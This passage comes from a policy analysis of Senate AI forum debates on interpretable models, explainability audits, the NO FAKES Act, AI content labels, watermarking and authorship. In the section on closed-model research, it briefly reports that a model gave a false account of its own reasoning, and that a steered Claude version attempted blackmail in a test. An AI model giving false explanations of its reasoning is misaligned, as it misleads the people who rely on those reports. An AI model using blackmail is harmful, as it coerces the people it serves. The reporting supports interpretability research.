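1. a man aged 18 to 20;
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
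3. of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

The rules came from software described by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote. The software looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

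where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The software rules out whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, it can certify that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data.

The researchers used records from Broward County, Florida, and measured accuracy on people whose records were not used in training. On average, the rule list was right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. The racial disparities were similar. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculated that if staff enter 1 percent of COMPAS's factors wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

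The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owner published it. A disclosure rule alone might therefore make COMPAS understandable. The rule lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the same data, which is better evidence for her claim. Equal accuracy does not mean that a judge should use either COMPAS or the rule lists, since both were wrong about one person in three.

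Rudin's proposed ban would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to show whether an equally accurate interpretable model could exist. The software's certificate covers only one kind of model on one dataset, and Rudin accepts that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. In 2018 she put the burden on the companies selling black boxes. She also suggested a weaker rule, under which a company could introduce a black box if it reported how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. That seems the better place for Congress to start, because it would give courts and hospitals a figure to compare without requiring regulators to prove that an equally accurate interpretable model is impossible.

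Many companies would rather keep their black box and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin rejects this because the explanation usually comes from a second model that only approximates the first. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent. Even when they agree, the second model may have used different information. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data she studied, so an explanation could give race as the reason for a score calculated without it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

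### Why language models are different

Rudin listed language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. Each column in a court record already means something, such as age or number of past offences, and the outcome is so uncertain that a more complicated model may predict it no better. A language model works with word fragments that mean little on their own, and it selects from thousands of them at every step.

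Her laboratory has made some deep learning models easier to follow. One of them, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of typical birds of each species and adding up the scores. But sorting pictures into known species is a much narrower task than writing a paragraph, so ProtoPNet is weak evidence that anyone could build an interpretable chatbot.

Her rule could still apply to some uses of a language model. If a bank asked a chatbot to decide on home loans, it would be using a black box for a job that a points score might do as well. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in a statement to another of the forums that AI used to make decisions in high-impact areas mostly relies on simple regression, a statistical method based on century-old principles. If such a model is hard to understand, it may well be because its details are kept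 secret.

This helps explain why Rudin and Farhadi reached opposite conclusions. Farhadi called regulation of explainability "premature" because researchers do not yet know why AI systems make certain decisions. That reason is reasonable for a large language model but not for a three-rule list.

Brooks took a position between them. He admitted it can be hard to understand how any model gets from an input to an output, and called this a "major limitation" in consequential decisions. He expected standardised testing to provide most of the assurance, but accepted that systems in areas such as health care and finance might face stricter requirements, including for interpretability.

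Tests can show how often a system fails, but a particular applicant cannot learn from them whether it failed in her case. Rudin wanted testing as well as interpretable models. She gave the example of DNA software used by New York City's medical examiner. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, which revealed problems with the software's accuracy, and the office eventually stopped using it. The judge later cited estimates that the software had a more than 50 percent chance of reaching a wrong conclusion when a sample mixed DNA from four or more people.

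The Senate AI Working Group moved slightly towards Rudin's view in its roadmap. It wrote that the opacity of some AI systems "may be unacceptable" where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, but it did not propose a ban.

### Other ways to hold a system to account

Capps wanted the results of any AI used in decisions about parole, medical treatment, college admission or credit to be traceable to the source data. He accepted black-box systems for customer-service chatbots. Howso sells a method that makes results traceable by keeping the original records and comparing each new case with the most similar ones. If the ten most similar loan applicants were all approved, the system recommends approval and can show their records. If only six were approved, it reports that its result is uncertain.

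His method makes a decision easier to inspect but not necessarily fairer. If a bank wrongly refused similar applicants in the past, the system may repeat the mistake, although an auditor would be more likely to notice it. The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. Showing an applicant other people's credit records would also raise privacy problems.

Nicol Turner Lee focused more on what a person can do after an unfair decision. In Brookings' *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, she called for plain-language disclosures when companies use high-risk AI. She also suggested a rating modelled on Energy Star, the label for efficient appliances, and a commission to work out wider rules. Her strongest proposal was a private right of action, which would let people sue over harm from AI. Without that right, a rejected borrower might receive a clear explanation of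 a discriminatory decision but have no practical way to challenge it.

Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, wanted every company involved in an AI system to make disclosures, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that builds a product on it. Companies would report on each system's performance, fairness and risks, and on the share of their investment that goes to safety and governance. She proposed "assurance sandboxes", where companies could work with regulators to test their compliance and have a grace period before penalties applied. An independent federal agency or Cabinet-level official would oversee AI. Her company, Credo AI, sells software and reports for this work, so it would gain customers from such a law. The grace period would partly address Brooks's concern about small developers.

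Andrew Trask's group, OpenMined, offered a way around the conflict between disclosure and trade secrets. Its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* described how an outside researcher could put a statistical question to a company's system and get a verified answer without seeing the data or the model. In its main example, a researcher wants to know whether an AI platform affects its users' mental health. The platform has records of what people saw, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has health records, but neither can hand over its data. The researcher could use encryption that allows calculations on hidden data to get the combined result without moving either set of records.

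The same approach might let a publisher ask how many of its articles are in a training set without seeing the rest. It would work only if the developer had kept records and agreed to the question, or if a law required the developer to answer. OpenMined had worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X to let outside researchers study their recommendation systems, but acknowledged that few companies had deployed the technology.

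### Research inside closed models

Farhadi also told the senators that researchers "cannot make progress" on explainability with closed models. Companies have since made progress on their own. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameters are secret, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and used it to trace the steps behind individual answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. They then replaced the Texas signal with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

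They also found that the model's account of its own reasoning could be wrong. The model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when it was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. A bank that asked a chatbot to explain a loan refusal could likewise get a plausible but false answer. The tracing method cannot yet replace asking the model, since it gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

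Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reported that strengthening an internal signal associated with desperation made a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to attempt blackmail in a test.

These results disprove Farhadi's claim as he worded it, but outsiders still cannot repeat the experiments on Claude. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for applying its tracing method to open models, where anyone can check the findings. The method needs a model's parameters but not its training data, so it can be used on a model that is open in Brooks's sense, whereas OLMoTrace also needs the training data.

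## Rules for AI output: voices, likenesses, labels and authorship

Unlike rules on training and record-keeping, which would mainly bind developers, rules on output would also bind users of AI, including film studios. The studios and the actors' union disagreed about these output rules.

### Why copyright does not cover a voice or a face

Copyright protects works fixed in a lasting form, such as a recording or a film, but a person's voice or face is not a work. A record company can stop people from copying its recording of a singer, but section 114 of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that merely imitates the sound. An AI-made song in a star's voice is therefore likely to infringe copyright only if it also copies a protected tune, lyric or recording.

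State law fills part of this gap. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. In 1988 a federal appeals court applied California's version in Bette Midler's favour, after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial. But these laws vary from state to state and mostly cover advertising and merchandise, so they may not cover a cloned voice singing on a streaming service.

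Democratic senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis released a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act on 12 October 2023, seven weeks before the forum. The draft would have created a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. According to the National Law Review, nearly anyone could have sued without showing that their identity had commercial value, and the right would have lasted for 70 years after death. Many state rights end when the person dies.

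### The actors, the record company and the studios

Miller reported that federal protection for digital likenesses was one of the biggest points of tension at the forum. Crabtree-Ireland wanted everyone to have a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness. His union, SAG-AFTRA, had just ended a four-month strike with a settlement that gave actors rights to informed consent and payment when studios use their replicas. But the settlement covered only film, television and streaming productions, so it did not bind a stranger who clones a singer's voice at home.

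He had a personal example. While union members were voting on the settlement, someone made a deepfake in which he appeared to say things about the contract that he did not believe. The video could have misled voters, whereas the harm he described to actors was that their "digital self" could take their work. A law that only stopped replicas from replacing performers would not have helped him, because the video did not cost him an acting job.

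Kooker also backed the draft. Sony Music had sent platforms close to 10,000 takedown requests over deepfakes of its artists, and he complained that platforms used legal loopholes to excuse delays. The federal takedown procedure covers copyright infringement, so a request about a voice alone has little legal force. His figure shows that imitation was common, but it does not measure how many requests the platforms refused or how much income the artists lost.

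Stability AI's position was less clear. Brooks wrote that existing law effectively governs the use of a protected likeness, but he also wrote that the company had urged Congress to review the rules on misleading or exploitative uses.

The Motion Picture Association would accept only a narrow law. Its argument had four steps:

1. A law on digital replicas restricts speech because of its content.
2. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional. To save it, the government must pass a test called strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.
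3. Stopping studios or anyone else from replacing professional performers without consent may be a compelling interest, because replacement could cost performers their living.
4. A narrowly tailored law must leave legitimate uses of replicas alone, including satire and historical films.

Not all courts accept the first two steps. In 2016 a federal appeals court followed much the same reasoning when it rejected a soldier's claim that the film *The Hurt Locker* had used his identity. But Crabtree-Ireland could quote a 1977 Supreme Court decision that let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. The Supreme Court did not apply strict scrutiny and compared the performer's right to patent and copyright. That case concerned a real performance, though, whereas a replica shows one that never happened. The association itself described the case law in this area as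 "in disarray".

It wanted the law to exempt at least:

- works of political, educational or news value, including comment, criticism and parody;
- documentaries, docudramas, and historical or biographical works;
- any portrayal of a person as himself or herself, however fictional;
- trivial or incidental uses.

### Two films under the studios' argument

Suppose a studio makes a drama about Richard Nixon in which a replica of him gives a speech he never gave. *Forrest Gump* put Nixon into an invented scene by altering old footage, and makeup and prosthetics helped turn Gary Oldman into Winston Churchill for *Darkest Hour*. The association argued that a replica does the same thing with greater realism. The replica may take a role from an actor who could have played Nixon, but a likeness right would not help that actor, because the face on screen is Nixon's. The studios' case is strong here,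 but the realism weakens it, because someone who sees a clip of the speech online may mistake it for real footage, which is less likely with an actor in makeup.

The studios' own argument supports the actors when a studio scans a living actress for one film and, without asking her, gives her replica the lead in the sequel. The replica does the job she would have been paid for, and the exemption for people portrayed as themselves doesn't apply because the replica plays a character.

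The two sides conflict over a film about the actress's own life. Under the exemption the association wanted, a studio could put a replica of her into a largely invented story about herself and pay her nothing. She is alive and could play the part or turn it down, so the reasons that justify the Nixon film are much weaker in her case.

The association also wanted federal law to override state replica laws for films, television and other expressive works, so that one set of rules would apply nationwide. Kooker wanted a federal right that "sets a floor across all fifty states". A floor would let states give performers more protection, which the studios wanted to prevent.

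### The NO FAKES Act since the forum

The studios came to support the bill. When its sponsors formally introduced it on 31 July 2024, the Motion Picture Association (2024) welcomed safeguards for "biopics, docudramas, parody and satire". That version lapsed, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and, with revisions, in May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the 2026 bill as the fourth version, including the 2023 draft.

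The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as introduced in May, gave the studios much of what they had asked for. It exempts replicas that portray a person as herself in a documentary, historical or biographical manner, "including some degree of fictionalization". The exemption does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that she took part in an authentic recording. The studio could probably still make its film about the actress without her consent, but it would have to make clear that she was not in it.

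The 2026 text also limits what performers can sign away. Soon after the first draft appeared, Rothman (2023) warned in *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers’ Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* that some of its provisions undercut the aim of protecting artists from replacement. Under the 2026 text, a living person could license the right but not transfer it. A licence could last no more than ten years, or five for a minor, and would have to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. These limits would not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA could negotiate its own terms. After death the right would last ten years, and heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, but only if they were still using the voice or likeness publicly.

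Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice. Websites built around users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies posted later, so Sony would not have to report the same file repeatedly. Penalties for platforms could reach $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that such penalties give platforms a financial reason to delete lawful material, but YouTube and TikTok supported the bill.

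The bill would block future state laws on digital replicas but preserve existing ones, according to S&P Global. Neither Sony nor the studios got everything they wanted. Studios would still have to follow existing state rules, and performers could not get new protections from the states.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, and the film studios urged Congress to enact it quickly. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz was worried about AI videos like those President Trump shares and about satirical sites such as The Onion. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Like the TRAIN Act, the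 bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill already exempts "bona fide" satire and parody, so Cruz's worry applies more to the takedown system than to the right itself. A platform that receives a complaint about a joke video risks a penalty only if it keeps the video up. The sponsors tried to reduce this problem in May 2026 with a counter-notice procedure that lets the person who posted the video contest its removal. But a political joke may no longer be topical by the time it is back online.

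Some states have passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices as well as their likenesses, and lets record companies enforce the rights of artists under contract to them. California passed two laws the same year. One makes some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable if they do not describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them. The other requires producers to get the heirs' consent before using a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording, with exemptions for satire, documentaries and biographical works.

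### Labels on songs and films

Kooker told the senators that the public should know whether a human being or a machine created the music they are hearing. Listeners might want to know this even when an AI-made song copies nobody's voice. Kooker distinguished human works from "entirely" AI-created ones, which leaves out works with both human and AI contributions. Sony itself was about to release one, a reissued album that fans could remix, with artwork that changed in response to their prompts. The musicians made the original recordings, a model transformed the material and the fan gave the instructions, so neither of Kooker's labels would describe the result.

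The studios opposed any requirement to label entertainment "MADE WITH AI", such as a scene that uses AI-assisted visual effects to show a superhero flying between skyscrapers. They argued that a compulsory label would hinder creative freedom and could violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. They accepted that Congress might require labels on realistic fakes that deceive consumers or mislead the public about political candidates.

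The practical objection to a broad labelling rule is at least as strong as the constitutional one. Studios use AI to sharpen details, correct colours and remove unwanted objects, so a broad rule would put the same label on almost every film and give viewers very little information. The constitutional objection is weaker against a line of text beside a song on a streaming service, because courts give the government more leeway to require plain factual information about products. Kooker's rule for entirely machine-made music would not apply to the superhero scene, so Sony and the studios disagreed less than they seemed to.

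### Marking files so that software can check them

Two guests sold technology for tracing where a file came from, and each pointed out a weakness in the other's method. Ibrahim (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, promoted an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and his own company, Truepic. A camera or AI service calculates a short code from the file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. It then digitally signs the code, together with details such as the date and the device, and attaches this record to the file. Editing software can add its own entries. A viewer who taps an icon sees the history, and a break in that history shows that something has interfered with it.

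Ibrahim's best evidence came from Ukraine, where an anti-corruption group used a system by Truepic and Microsoft to document damage to more than 600 cultural sites. According to the group, prosecutors opened at least ten investigations using the authenticated images. However, those photographers wanted their pictures to be verifiable, unlike someone making a deepfake. Ibrahim also acknowledged that most social media platforms strip authentication data from files, and that a valid record does not prove that a picture is truthful.

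McCormack (2023), in *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, argued that anyone can replace an attached record with a false one, even if the original had a digital signature. His company, Digimarc, hides a machine-readable code throughout the image or sound, so that the code can survive damage and changes of format. Ibrahim objected that only a platform with the right decoder can read watermarks. If the owner publishes the decoder, forgers can learn to remove the mark or add it to other files.

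The two methods work better together. If a website strips the signed record from a news photograph, a hidden watermark can still identify the picture and lead software back to the record. McCormack recommended this combination, though he called watermarks its most critical layer. He also wanted phones, computers and televisions to add and detect the marks, and thought a software update could bring this to billions of devices within weeks. That would depend on manufacturers agreeing, and on a common standard that did not yet exist.

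Neither method can show that an unmarked file is authentic. Stability AI marked the images people made through its own services, but anyone could download its open models and run them without adding a mark. McCormack proposed letting photographers and other creators mark authentic work as well, so that people would not have to rely only on the absence of a warning.

Recent laws favour hidden marks over visible labels on films. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The Act exempts services that offer only professionally made films, television or games. From January 2027, large platforms in California may not knowingly remove provenance data that meets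 widely adopted standards, which is close to what Ibrahim requested.

The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI output and disclosure of deepfakes. For obviously artistic or satirical works, the disclosure need not interfere with the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the credits might be enough. China's rules, in force since September 2025, are closer to what Kooker wanted because they require visible or audible notices on many kinds of AI-generated content.

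### Who is the author

Anyone may copy a work that has no copyright, so a studio or illustrator who uses AI needs to know how much of the result the law protects. Brooks accepted that a work with negligible human input may not qualify for registration with the Copyright Office. But he argued that a user "with clear expressive intent" who can show that they directed the AI system should be able to register the result, and he worried that the Office was giving human input too little weight. The Office had recently refused to register an image that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney, although Allen reported entering at least 624 prompts. Allen sued the following year.

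Holtgrewe, again quoting the entertainment unions' joint comments, argued that AI output deserves protection only when a person has shaped it. The unions consider a prompt "at most an idea", which nobody can own. Crabtree-Ireland agreed that a work's creative elements must come from a human. He cited a trial judge's August 2023 ruling against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author.

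Thaler lost again at a federal appeals court in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Because Thaler had told the Office that no human created the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much human direction is enough for copyright. The rulings also do not contradict Brooks, who had never claimed that a machine could be an author.

In a January 2025 report on that question, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give a user enough control over the result. As an example, it gave an AI system a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system supplied the cat's breed, markings and pose, and added a human hand that nobody had asked for. The Office saw no need for a new law. It accepted that people can own what they visibly contribute, such as a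 drawing of their own that remains recognisable in the output, or a creative arrangement or alteration of AI-made material.

The Office's approach is closer to the unions' position than to Brooks's, because a user can direct a system at length and still hold no copyright in the output. But it may not protect the jobs the unions wanted to keep. Holtgrewe feared that studios would hire animators as freelancers "to simply edit AI-generated content". The Office's approach gives studios a reason to do this, because a human editor's changes can be copyrighted.
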